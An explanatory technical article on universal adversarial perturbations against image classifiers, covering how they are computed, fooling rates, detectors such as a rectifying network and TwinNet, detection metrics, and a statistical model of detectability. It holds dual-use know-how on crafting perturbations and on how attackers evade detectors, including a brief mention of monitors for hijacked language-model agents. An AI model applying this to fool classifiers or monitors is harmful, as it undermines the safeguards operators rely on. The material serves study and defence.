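# How Detectable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Are, and How Their Constraints Change This

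## Universal perturbations, their limits, and what counts as detection

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that changes an image classifier's answer when added to almost any photograph. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "balloon" or "Labrador". Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change computed for one picture can flip its label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) then found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one pattern can do this to most pictures.

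An attacker who has such a pattern can reuse it without extra work until it is detected. The chance of detection depends on the limits placed on the pattern and on who or what examines the inputs.

### The definition and the two norms

Write x for an image (a long list of pixel values, each from 0 to 255), v for the pattern and k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x. The pattern v is universal if it meets two conditions:

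‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the pattern's size, which is measured by a norm (the bars), to at most ξ, the norm bound or budget. The second sets a minimum level of success. δ is the share of images whose label may stay the same, so with δ = 0.2 the pattern must change the label on at least 80% of natural images. The share that actually changes is the fooling rate. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017), which presents the first defence built specifically against these patterns, instead uses δ for the share that changes.

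The fooling rate measures how often the pattern changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. If a classifier mistakes a turtle for a whale and the pattern changes its prediction to "turtle", that image counts as fooled.

Two norms dominate the literature. The maximum norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Take an image of four grey pixels and three possible patterns:

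| Changes to the four pixels | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5, −5, 5, −5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 | 10 | 20 |

A Euclidean budget of 10 allows the first two patterns but not the third. A maximum-norm budget of 5 allows only the second. So the Euclidean norm allows large changes concentrated in a few pixels, while the maximum norm allows every pixel to change up to the limit.

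In real images the gap between the two norms is much wider. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a pattern that changes each of them by 10 has a Euclidean norm of about 3,880, the largest possible at a maximum norm of 10. Patterns found by a search have smaller Euclidean norms. At the same maximum norm, Akhtar and colleagues measured averages of about 2,400 for one network and 2,850 for two others.

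### The first algorithm and what it achieved

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised a search that starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. It adds the current pattern to each image and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the search moves on to the next image. If not, the search computes the smallest further change that would move the image across the decision boundary, the surface that separates one label from another, and adds that change to the pattern. Other methods start from a different pattern, which can change the one they arrive at.

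The sum may now exceed the bound, so the algorithm projects it back by replacing it with the nearest pattern that obeys the bound. Under the maximum norm, projection cuts every value beyond ±ξ to ±ξ. Under the Euclidean norm, it shrinks the whole pattern by one factor. A change that suits one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once the fooling rate on the sample images reaches its target. It accepts any pattern within the bound that reaches this target, so the result may not be the smallest universal pattern.

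For the main experiment, the team searched for perturbations using 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the fooling rate on 50,000 validation images not used in the search. They limited each perturbation to a maximum norm of 10 or a Euclidean norm of 2,000. The average validation image has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so each limit is about 4% of the image's norm.

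| Network | Fooling rate, maximum norm 10 | Fooling rate, Euclidean norm 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The perturbation's size alone does not explain these rates. On CaffeNet, random noise with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changed the label of 10% of images, while the universal pattern with the same norm changed the label of 85%. The team estimated that random noise would need a norm of around 20,000 to change the label of most images.

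A universal perturbation's effect depends on its direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest route to the decision boundary for many validation images and found that these routes were concentrated in a small part of the space of possible directions. A pattern picked at random from the 100 leading directions fooled nearly 38% of new images. Photographs of quite different things therefore share directions in which the classifier is easily fooled. This would explain why the search needs so little data. On GoogLeNet, a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled more than 30% of the validation set.

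All six networks date from 2015 or earlier, but the weakness also appears in newer models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested one pattern with a maximum norm of 12 on nine versions of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text. None of the nine had been used to find the pattern, and most were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. The average success rate was 75.6% over eight image collections, and 63.4% on ImageNet. On four large vision-language models, which write captions and answer questions about pictures, the success rate ranged from 4% to 67% depending on the model and the task.

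Those percentages do not belong in the table above because they are not fooling rates. Huang and colleagues define success as the relative drop in the model's score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success. Changing one wrong answer to another raises the fooling rate but does not affect this measure.

### Image-specific perturbations and patches

Most research on adversarial images concerns perturbations made for one image at a time, which the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) calls "per-instance". An attacker who uses them must solve a new optimisation problem for every image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern and adds it to every image.

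A universal perturbation is larger than one made for a single image, and the 2016 figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. In theory, the random noise needed to change an image's label is larger than the smallest image-specific perturbation by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of pixel values. With noise of norm 20,000 and d near 150,000, the smallest image-specific perturbation would have a norm of about 50. The universal perturbation has a norm of 2,000, about forty times larger, which makes it easier to detect, other things being equal.

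An adversarial patch replaces a small region of the picture, often with something garish, without any attempt to keep the pixel changes small. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts local patches in a separate class from image-wide noise and from global transformations such as colour filters. Patches remain a threat, as *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) found that patch techniques developed for older convolutional networks also work on transformers. A patch can also be universal, meaning that one design works on many pictures. But anyone can see a patch, so the question is whether a viewer finds it odd.

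### What a defender can learn from reuse

A universal perturbation adds the same pattern v to every image, so a defender who averages many perturbed images gets the average clean image plus v. Averaging smooths out the differences between the images but leaves v unchanged. If the values at a given pixel vary across photographs with a standard deviation of 60, the average of 3,600 images has a standard deviation of 1 at that pixel, well below a pattern with changes of up to 10. Image-specific perturbations need not share a pattern that averaging would reveal.

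An attacker can make detection harder by switching patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their search five times on GoogLeNet, with the sample images in a different order each time, and got five different patterns. The normalised inner product between any two, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1. A detector that matched images against one of these patterns would respond at most a tenth as strongly to any of the other four.

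Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues also retrained VGG-F to try to make it withstand the attack. They used images with patterns added from a pool of ten, then searched for a new pattern against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, then rose to 80.0% after a second round with a new pool. Their conference poster (2017) attributes this to the diversity of universal perturbations.

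This is weaker evidence against detection than it looks. The retraining experiment tested a classifier's resistance, not a detector. Patterns with low inner products can also still have features in common, because the inner product compares them pixel by pixel. A fine texture and the same texture shifted by a few pixels can score close to zero. The team itself remarked that its five patterns look alike.

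A detector that responds to texture could therefore catch patterns absent from its training, and Akhtar and colleagues found that theirs did. For each norm, they trained it on 20 patterns, plus synthetic ones derived from these, and tested it on five others. No two of the 25 had an inner product above 0.15, but all came from the 2016 algorithm. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested the part of the same defence that cleans images on patterns made by another method, and the cleaning worked very poorly. What a defender learns from reuse seems to carry over to new patterns from the same method, but much less dependably to patterns from a different one.

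### Three questions under one word

The 2016 paper calls universal perturbations "quasi-imperceptible" and "relatively difficult to detect". It supports the first claim with example pictures and the second with an argument that such small changes hardly affect the distribution of the data. It did not test either claim with a panel of viewers or a detector. The two claims are separate, and "detectable" in this literature can mean any of three things.

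Detection can mean three things. Software may flag the image, normally without having the original, since with both it could find any change by subtracting one from the other. A person may see a difference when the altered image is beside the original. Or a person who has only the altered image may find it suspicious. Liu and colleagues tested the two human forms of detection separately with viewers, and observed that papers proposing attacks often claim stealth but rarely measure it.

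The answers can differ, since a slight, even brightening of a photograph may be obvious next to the original but unremarkable alone. Software can also detect changes that people miss. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to detect image-specific perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. For every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time, though the altered pictures looked the same as the originals to the researchers.

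Whether software can detect a perturbation also depends on what the attacker knows. When Metzen and colleagues let the attack use the detector's gradients, which show how to change an image to lower the detector's score, the same detector's accuracy dropped close to chance. A detector trained against such attacks kept its accuracy above 70%. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) still write in *Provable Adversarial Detection* that attackers routinely bypass earlier detection methods by adapting to them.

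### Hit rates, false alarms and "detection rate"

A detector typically computes a score for each image and flags those above a threshold. Its hit rate is the share of perturbed images it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, and a detector that flags every image has a hit rate of 100%, so a hit rate means very little without the false alarm rate.

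Accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images folds the two into one number:

accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, accuracy is 92.5%. A coin toss gives 50%.

Papers use "detection rate" for more than one of these quantities. Akhtar and colleagues use it for accuracy on a test set in which each image had a 50% chance of being perturbed. They report a detection rate of 94.6% in one test on GoogLeNet. A detector could get that score by catching 89.2% of perturbed images with no false alarms, or by catching 99.2% and wrongly flagging 10% of clean images, but few operators would consider the two results equally good. Metzen and colleagues use "detectability" for the same kind of accuracy.

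*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, describes the detection rate as the detector's accuracy but calculates it as a hit rate, the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. It counts only attacks that changed the label. This restriction matters for universal perturbations because, if a pattern has a fooling rate of 80%, a fifth of the images that contain it keep their label and are not counted. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also reports a hit rate as the detection rate, at a threshold set to reject 5% of clean images.

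It is better to fix the false alarm rate in advance, because a defender usually has plenty of clean images but no samples of future attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold from clean images alone, aiming at 2% false alarms, and reports the hit rate, also called recall. Its experiments, on image-specific attacks, also show that good results on a familiar attack may not carry over to others. One comparison detector did well on the attack used to build it, but its recall was near zero on one image set when the attack changed.

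Even a correctly measured accuracy figure can be misleading in practice, because perturbed images are presumably rare. If the detector above, with its 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate, checks 10,000 images of which 100 carry a pattern, it flags 90 of those and 495 clean ones, so more than five in six alarms are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) documents the same effect in software that monitors language-model agents for signs of hijacking. One detector would rank a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of traffic and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

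## The size limit and its effect on a trained detector

The norm bound does not account for most of a pattern's detectability, although larger patterns should be easier for software to detect, other things being equal. In one test of the detector that Akhtar, Liu and Mian built, accuracy was 17 points lower than usual, even though the patterns were larger than those it was trained on.

### What the two bounds allow

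A maximum norm of 10 and a Euclidean norm of 2,000 are in different units. Dividing the Euclidean norm by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square change, a typical change per value that can be compared with the maximum norm. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388.

| Pattern | Euclidean norm | Root-mean-square change |
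|---|---|---|
| Any pattern at the Euclidean bound | 2,000 | 5.2 levels |
| Values spread evenly between −10 and 10 | 2,240 | 5.8 levels |
| Average maximum-norm pattern for GoogLeNet | 2,400 | 6.2 levels |
| Average maximum-norm pattern for CaffeNet and VGG-F | 2,850 | 7.3 levels |
| Every value changed by exactly 10 | 3,880 | 10 levels |

The third and fourth rows are averages that Akhtar and colleagues measured, and the other rows are calculated. A pattern's energy is the sum of its squared changes. A maximum norm of 10 allows almost four times as much energy as a Euclidean norm of 2,000, but the patterns that the search finds use only about 38% of that limit for GoogLeNet and 54% for the other two networks.

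The Euclidean bound of 2,000 doesn't limit the change to any single value, so an attacker could use all of it to change 61 of the 150,528 values by the full 255 levels each, which would be visible.

A Euclidean norm also means little without the size of the image. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, a norm of 2,000 would be a root-mean-square change of 36 levels. The maximum norm can be interpreted without knowing the image size. Papers often write it on a scale from 0 to 1, where a budget of 12 becomes 12/255.

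### A detector that examines what a repair removes

Akhtar and colleagues put two components in front of an existing classifier. One repairs images and the other decides whether an image needed repair.

The repair component is the perturbation rectifying network, a small convolutional network that takes in an image and outputs another of the same size. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed and only the rectifier learns. It is trained so that the classifier gives the repaired image the same label it gave the clean original. Half the training images are clean, which teaches the rectifier to leave such images mostly alone. The rectifier has to remove only enough of the pattern to restore the label, so some of the pattern can remain and the output need not look clean.

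The detector then works in four steps:

1. It subtracts the rectifier's output from its input, which leaves whatever the rectifier removed.
2. It turns this remainder into a grey image and applies the discrete cosine transform, which writes the remainder as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength.
3. It takes the logarithm of the absolute value of every coefficient.
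4. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, labels the result "clean" or "perturbed".

If the verdict is "perturbed", the classifier receives the repaired image. Otherwise it receives the original.

If the rectifier removes a fixed proportion of any pattern, doubling the pattern adds the same constant to the logarithm of every coefficient, while changing its shape alters the coefficients relative to one another. The support vector machine can therefore learn to use both size and shape. Converting to grey loses information because changes of opposite sign in the colour channels partly cancel, so two patterns with the same Euclidean norm can leave grey remainders of quite different strength.

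Akhtar and colleagues had also tried to counter the perturbations with the cosine transform, deleting weak coefficients from the image much as JPEG compression does. In their supplementary experiment, GoogLeNet classified 69.3% of the clean test images correctly. The best setting of the cosine method brought its accuracy on perturbed images to 47.9%, compared with 66.0% for the rectifier.

### Fifty patterns for each network

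The team computed 50 patterns for each of three networks (GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-F) with the 2016 algorithm. Half had a maximum norm of 10 and half a Euclidean norm of 2,000, and each had a fooling rate of at least 80%. The team used 20 patterns from each group of 25 for training and the other five for testing.

Twenty patterns are few for training a network, but computing one for GoogLeNet took several hours, so the team made synthetic ones. The procedure starts from a blank pattern and takes small random steps along the directions of the real patterns. For the Euclidean group, it stops at a norm of 2,000. For the maximum-norm group, it stops when any value reaches 10 and keeps the result only if its Euclidean norm is at least the average of the real patterns' norms. This produced 230 extra patterns per group, taking one minute for the Euclidean group and ten minutes for the maximum-norm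 group.

The 250 patterns in each enlarged group are less varied than 250 real patterns would be, because all the synthetic ones are mixtures of the same twenty. In the paper's two illustrated examples, the synthetic pattern's inner product with the nearest real pattern is 0.71 and 0.83, whereas no two real patterns in a group had an inner product above 0.15. The patterns in the Euclidean group are also all essentially the same size, so a detector trained on them was never given one with a size much below or above 2,000.

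To train the detector, the team cropped 40,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set in five ways each and added a pattern to about half of the 200,000 crops. The test used 10,000 other photographs, each with a 50% chance of carrying one of the five test patterns, so both the photographs and the patterns were new to the detector. Detection accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points when the test used only photographs that the classifier labeled correctly without a pattern. The figures below come from the full test set.

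| Network | Norm of the training patterns | Accuracy on Euclidean-norm patterns | Accuracy on maximum-norm patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Euclidean | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| GoogLeNet | Maximum | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| CaffeNet | Euclidean | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| CaffeNet | Maximum | 84.2% | 97.8% |
| VGG-F | Euclidean | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG-F | Maximum | 92.5% | 98.6% |

When the norms matched, accuracy was between 92.5% and 98.6%. A mismatch made little difference in four of the six cases, but it lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 81.3% for GoogLeNet's maximum-norm patterns and from 98.1% to 84.2% for CaffeNet's Euclidean patterns.

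The paper does not split these accuracies into hits and false alarms, but the table allows an estimate. The two figures in each row belong to the same detector, and its false alarm rate depends only on clean images, so that rate should be about the same in both columns. The whole gap between the columns must then come from the hit rate. Accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images changes by half as much as the hit rate, so the fall from 94.6% to 81.3% in the top row means that the hit rate fell by about 27 points. The 94.6% accuracy also means that the detector's false alarm rate is at most 10.8%. The hit rate on GoogLeNet's maximum-norm patterns was therefore between about 63% and 73%, so the detector missed about a third of these perturbed images, which is considerably worse than the 81.3% accuracy suggests.

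### Does the Euclidean norm explain the drop?

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the maximum-norm patterns for GoogLeNet were harder to detect because their average Euclidean norm was lower (2,400 against 2,850).

This explanation is incomplete. The detector had trained on patterns with a norm of 2,000 and detected new ones of that size with 94.6% accuracy. The patterns it missed were larger, with about 1.4 times the energy. They were not inherently hard to detect, since the detector trained on maximum-norm patterns reached 98.5% accuracy on them.

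Larger patterns seem somewhat easier to detect. Both VGG-F detectors, one trained on each kind of pattern, scored 92.5% on patterns of norm 2,000 and about 98% on those of norm 2,850. Five of the six detectors did at least as well on the larger maximum-norm patterns as on the Euclidean ones, to within 0.2 points. Only the GoogLeNet detector trained on Euclidean patterns did clearly worse on the larger ones.

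Size alone may not explain the CaffeNet drop, which the paper does not discuss. That detector was trained on patterns of about 2,850 and then tested on patterns of 2,000, so it may have learned to expect strong remainders and classified weaker ones as clean. But the VGG-F detector faced the same reduction and did exactly as well as the one trained on Euclidean patterns. An explanation based only on size would have to account for this difference between the networks.

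That leaves shape as the most likely cause. The maximum norm cuts off a pattern's peaks while the Euclidean norm leaves them in, so the two kinds of pattern can have different profiles after the cosine transform. The rectifier still worked well when the norm changed. Trained on Euclidean patterns, it restored GoogLeNet's accuracy on a mix of clean and maximum-norm images to 93.8% of the clean level, compared with 95.6% when the norms matched. The problem therefore seems to be how the support vector machine classified the remainder, though restored labels are only indirect evidence of what the rectifier removed.

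Chance could also have affected the result, because each test used only five patterns. Each pattern was applied to about a fifth of the perturbed images, so one that escaped detection completely would lower the hit rate by about 20 percentage points. The paper gives no results per pattern. Running the same detector on the same GoogLeNet patterns, rescaled to norms of 2,000, 2,400 and 2,850, would separate the effect of size from that of shape, but Akhtar and colleagues report no such test.

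### What the misses cost

The mismatch harmed the complete defence much less than the detector. Akhtar and colleagues define the defence rate as the classifier's accuracy with both components in place, as a share of its accuracy on clean images. For GoogLeNet's maximum-norm patterns it was 94.3% with mismatched norms and 96.4% with matched ones, a difference of about two points. (The headline success rate in the paper's abstract, 97.5% in the first version and 96.4% in the conference version, is a defence rate as well. It is easy to mistake for a detection rate.)

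The two-point fall in the defence rate is surprisingly small. A missed image goes to the classifier with its pattern intact, and these patterns cut accuracy by roughly three quarters. If the misses had been a random sample of perturbed images, the defence rate would have fallen by around ten points. The figures are consistent only if the detector mostly missed images on which the pattern did no harm, either because it didn't change the label or because the classifier was already wrong about the clean photograph. This is reassuring for an operator who cares about wrong labels, but less so for one who wants to know that an attack is under way.

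The paper also tested the defence on patterns computed for a different network from the one used in training. For maximum-norm patterns, defence rates were about 74% when the training patterns came from GoogLeNet and the test patterns from one of the other two networks, and between 85% and 94% in all other cases. The paper gives no detection accuracies for these tests.

In the 2018 test in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the rectifier did poorly on a new kind of pattern, made by a different algorithm, and several simple image transformations protected GoogLeNet better. *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a detector based on a likelihood ratio that was more accurate than this system and ran at least 100 times faster.

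Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the rectifier secret, because an attacker who had it could compute a pattern against the rectifier and the classifier together. They add that such patterns would be stronger and therefore easier to detect, but they report no experiment to support this, and their own GoogLeNet result gives reason to doubt it. An attacker who knew the detector could also choose a pattern's shape to suit it, much as in the adaptive attacks on Metzen and colleagues' 2017 detector.

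### TwinNet and the size of a pattern inside the network

Ruan and Dai's detector, in *TwinNet* (2018), compares the outputs of two classifiers instead of examining the pixels. One is the classifier under protection. The other, the shadow classifier, shares its feature layers but has new final layers, which Ruan and Dai trained to give every image, clean or perturbed, the wrong label that a universal pattern would cause. The two classifiers should disagree on a clean image and both give the wrong label on a perturbed one, so close agreement is the sign of an attack.

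They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and their perturbed copies. The perturbations were six patterns that the 2016 team had published, one for each network, all with a maximum norm of 10. The last column below gives the accuracy calculated for an equal mix of original and perturbed photographs, for comparison with the Akhtar detector.

| Network | Fooling rate of the pattern | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
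|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 73.3% | 6.1% | 83.6% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 70.2% | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 66.6% | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 76.8% | 6.0% | 85.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 6.1% | 84.6% |

On the three networks that both teams used, this is 15 to 19 points below the Akhtar detector with matched norms. If anything, the comparison favors TwinNet, because Ruan and Dai seem to have used the same pattern for training and for this test. They also ran GoogLeNet's detector on the patterns of the other five networks. Its hit rate ranged from 59% to 77% and averaged 70%, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%, so it did only about three points worse on average with unfamiliar patterns. TwinNet's consistency across patterns may partly make up for its lower accuracy, although all six patterns came from one algorithm.

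Ruan and Dai also report a fooling rate after their defence, such as 29.8% for CaffeNet. This rate is 100% minus the hit rate, so it counts every missed image as fooled, even if its label did not change.

TwinNet's detection rate does not consistently rise with the size of the pattern. All six patterns have the same maximum norm. If their Euclidean norms were similar to those that Akhtar and colleagues measured, the CaffeNet and VGG-F patterns were larger than GoogLeNet's, yet TwinNet detected them less often. These two patterns also had the highest fooling rates, so a pattern that fools the classifier more often is not necessarily easier to detect.

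A detector of this kind responds to what a pattern does inside the network, where a small change in the pixels can become a large one. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tracked this growth by measuring the entropy of each layer, which is high when activity is spread over many units and low when a few dominate. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy than the clean ones, and in the deepest layers the two groups separated clearly. There, the network responded to perturbed images much as it did to the pattern alone, with the photograph acting like background noise. Sun and colleagues used the finding to retrain classifiers rather than to build a detector, but it suggests that a detector would work better on the deep layers than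 on the pixels.

### Budgets and detectors since 2025

Recent detectors support a link between size and detection, with qualifications. Most of this work concerns adversarial perturbations in general, not universal ones.

Kaul and colleagues' detector compares an image's nearest neighbours in two spaces. One is the network's features, and the other is a version of the image in which each pixel value is rounded to a prime number under the control of a secret key. A perturbation disturbs the two differently, which creates a gap between clean and perturbed images. They proved that, under their assumptions, this gap grows with the perturbation's strength, and they checked this at maximum norms of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

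*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) similarly reports that a larger attack budget moves CLIP's representation of an image further from the clean one. A simple detector that classified images by their distance from the expected endpoint of this shift worked reasonably well. One weakness was that it relied on all attacks producing similar shifts.

A large budget can help the attacker avoid detection. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes detectors that catch almost every perturbation within a limited Euclidean norm but can miss larger ones. Designing for a larger budget can also cause more false alarms. In the paper's experiments, the false alarm rate of a comparison detector climbed rapidly as the budget rose. A detector thus works well over a range of sizes, and larger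 perturbations are easier to detect only within that range, if at all.

A detector's accuracy also depends on which part of the model it examines. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports that its detector lost much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar attack when it used features from the layer linking the image and language parts of the model, but kept its performance when it used features from the first block of the image encoder. This seems to conflict with the entropy results, where the early layers showed almost no effect. However, the attacks, models and measurements all differ, and averaging over a layer can hide a few features that reveal an attack.

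The attacker's gain from a larger budget is much better documented. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) computed universal patterns on four networks at maximum norms of 8, 10 and 16, and tested each pattern on all four. Their method needs no photographs because it draws its training samples from the pattern itself as it develops. The table gives the average fooling rates.

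| Network used to compute the pattern | Budget 8 | Budget 10 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 87.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.5% | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 50.8% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 50.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |

Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raises the average fooling rate over all four rows from 49% to 85%. It also doubles the largest possible Euclidean norm of a pattern, from about 3,100 to about 6,200, which quadruples the energy the pattern may carry. Lee and colleagues note that artefacts become more visible at the higher budgets, and that universal patterns show up most in pictures with large plain areas. They tested JPEG compression and adversarially trained classifiers as defences, again measuring fooling rates, but did not test a detector. The table therefore shows how much an attacker gains from each increase in size, but not how many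 more perturbed images a detector would catch.

The gain depends on the target model. At a budget of 10, a pattern that Lee and colleagues computed on DeiT III, a vision transformer, changed that model's answer on only 9.5% of images, while one computed on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, changed ConvNeXt's answer on 86.6%. They attribute the difference to the method, which was designed for convolutional networks. This is plausible, since Huang and colleagues' patterns did well on transformers with a budget of 12.

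Raising the size limit also brings diminishing returns. *LAMP* (2026) describes universal patterns for vision-language models that take several images at once. Success rose markedly as the limit increased to 12, but above that the patterns became easier to see and not much more effective. An attacker then has little reason to exceed 12, so a defender should not count on encountering larger patterns.

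### An average limit in place of a strict one

Besides the nominal budget, the range of valid pixel values also limits the pattern's size. Each value must stay between 0 and 255, and the search for a pattern usually enforces this by clipping, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The pattern can therefore only brighten a black pixel and only darken a white one.

Many searches clip the pattern to suit whichever image they are working on. *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can severely shrink the usable budget. Jin and colleagues prove that if such a search settles on a final pattern, that pattern must satisfy the limits of every image in the sample at once. If a pixel is black in one photograph and white in another, the only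 change that suits both is zero, because a black pixel can only get lighter and a white one only darker. With enough photographs, this could happen at every pixel, leaving only a blank pattern. In practice, searches do find working patterns, presumably because they stop before they settle in this strict sense.

Their remedy is the "expected constraint", which replaces the strictest limits with average ones. For each pixel value, the lower limit is the lowest change that each image permits, averaged over all images, and the upper limit is the average of the highest. Suppose the budget is 10 and a pixel is black in 10% of photographs, white in 5%, and at least 10 levels from both extremes in the rest. The lower limit is 0 for the black cases and −10 for all others, which averages −9. The upper limit is 0 for the white cases and +10 for all others, which averages +9.5. The expected constraint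 therefore allows nearly the full budget at this pixel, where the strict rule would allow no change.

The pattern will then sometimes overshoot on a particular image, and clipping removes the excess. For a single pixel value, Jin and colleagues bound the probability of losing at least ϱ levels when the budget is ε:

P( loss ≥ ϱ ) ≤ exp( −2ϱ² / ε² )

With a budget of 10, the chance of losing 5 levels or more is at most 61%, and the chance of losing all 10 is at most 14%. These guarantees are loose, since in the example above an increase of 9.5 loses 5 levels or more only at the white pixels, in 5% of photographs.

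The change could make the pattern easier or harder to detect. The maximum norm stays the same, but the search can use more of it, so the pattern may have a higher Euclidean norm and leave a stronger trace. But clipping alters the pattern differently in each photograph, so the images share it less exactly. Jin and colleagues' main results cover how well a pattern carries over from the images used in the search to new ones, and they do not address detection.

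## The direction of the perturbation and the statistics of detection

The direction of a pattern v is its orientation in pixel space regardless of size, written v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean norm. Rearranging the pattern's pixel changes alters its direction, but strengthening the pattern does not. The mismatched tests of the rectifying-network detector suggested that direction matters, but they did not measure its effect. A simplified statistical model of photographs lets us calculate such an effect.

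### The best test for a known pattern

Suppose that clean images follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that the defender knows the pattern v. The mean m is the average image. The covariance S is a table that records how much each pixel value varies and how closely each pair of values varies together. Adding v shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread, so the probability densities of clean and perturbed images are

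p₀(x) ∝ exp( −½ (x − m)′ S⁻¹ (x − m) )

p₁(x) ∝ exp( −½ (x − m − v)′ S⁻¹ (x − m − v) )

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number. S⁻¹, the inverse of S, gives little weight to directions in which photographs vary a lot.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem of statistics, the best test flags an image when p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false alarm rate has a higher hit rate. The logarithm of the ratio is

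ln( p₁(x)/p₀(x) ) = v′S⁻¹(x − m) − ½ v′S⁻¹v

The last term is the same for every image, so the threshold can absorb it. This leaves the score

T(x) = v′S⁻¹(x − m)

On clean images the score averages 0, and on perturbed images it averages v′S⁻¹v. Its variance is v′S⁻¹v in both cases. The detectability index d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d = v′S⁻¹v / √(v′S⁻¹v) = √(v′S⁻¹v)

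For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average. The hit rate is then Φ(d − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Detectability index | Hit rate at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 99.96% |

Doubling a pattern's size doubles its index. The effect of direction is easiest to see along the principal components of the images, which are axes along which they vary independently. If the pattern has amplitude aᵢ along an axis where clean images have standard deviation sᵢ, then

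d² = (a₁/s₁)² + (a₂/s₂)² + …

If two components have natural standard deviations of 100 and 2, a pattern with amplitude 10 has an index of 10/100 = 0.1 in the first and 10/2 = 5 in the second. The best test catches 6% of images with the first pattern and nearly all images with the second, even though the patterns are the same size. In the first component, an attacker could raise the amplitude to 100 and still have an index of only 1.

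Mixing the two components helps the attacker less than it might seem. If the pattern keeps its norm of 10 but splits its energy equally, the amplitude in each component is 7.07 and the index is still 3.5. To stay hidden, a pattern must avoid almost completely the components in which photographs vary little. In photographs these are mostly fine textures, whereas gradual changes of brightness vary a lot from one picture to the next. (Which of them people can see is a separate matter.)

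The attacker can't choose the direction freely, because the pattern also has to fool the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions that fool it are concentrated in a small part of pixel space. The model predicts that the less photographs vary along these directions, the easier the pattern is to detect.

### Limits of the Gaussian model

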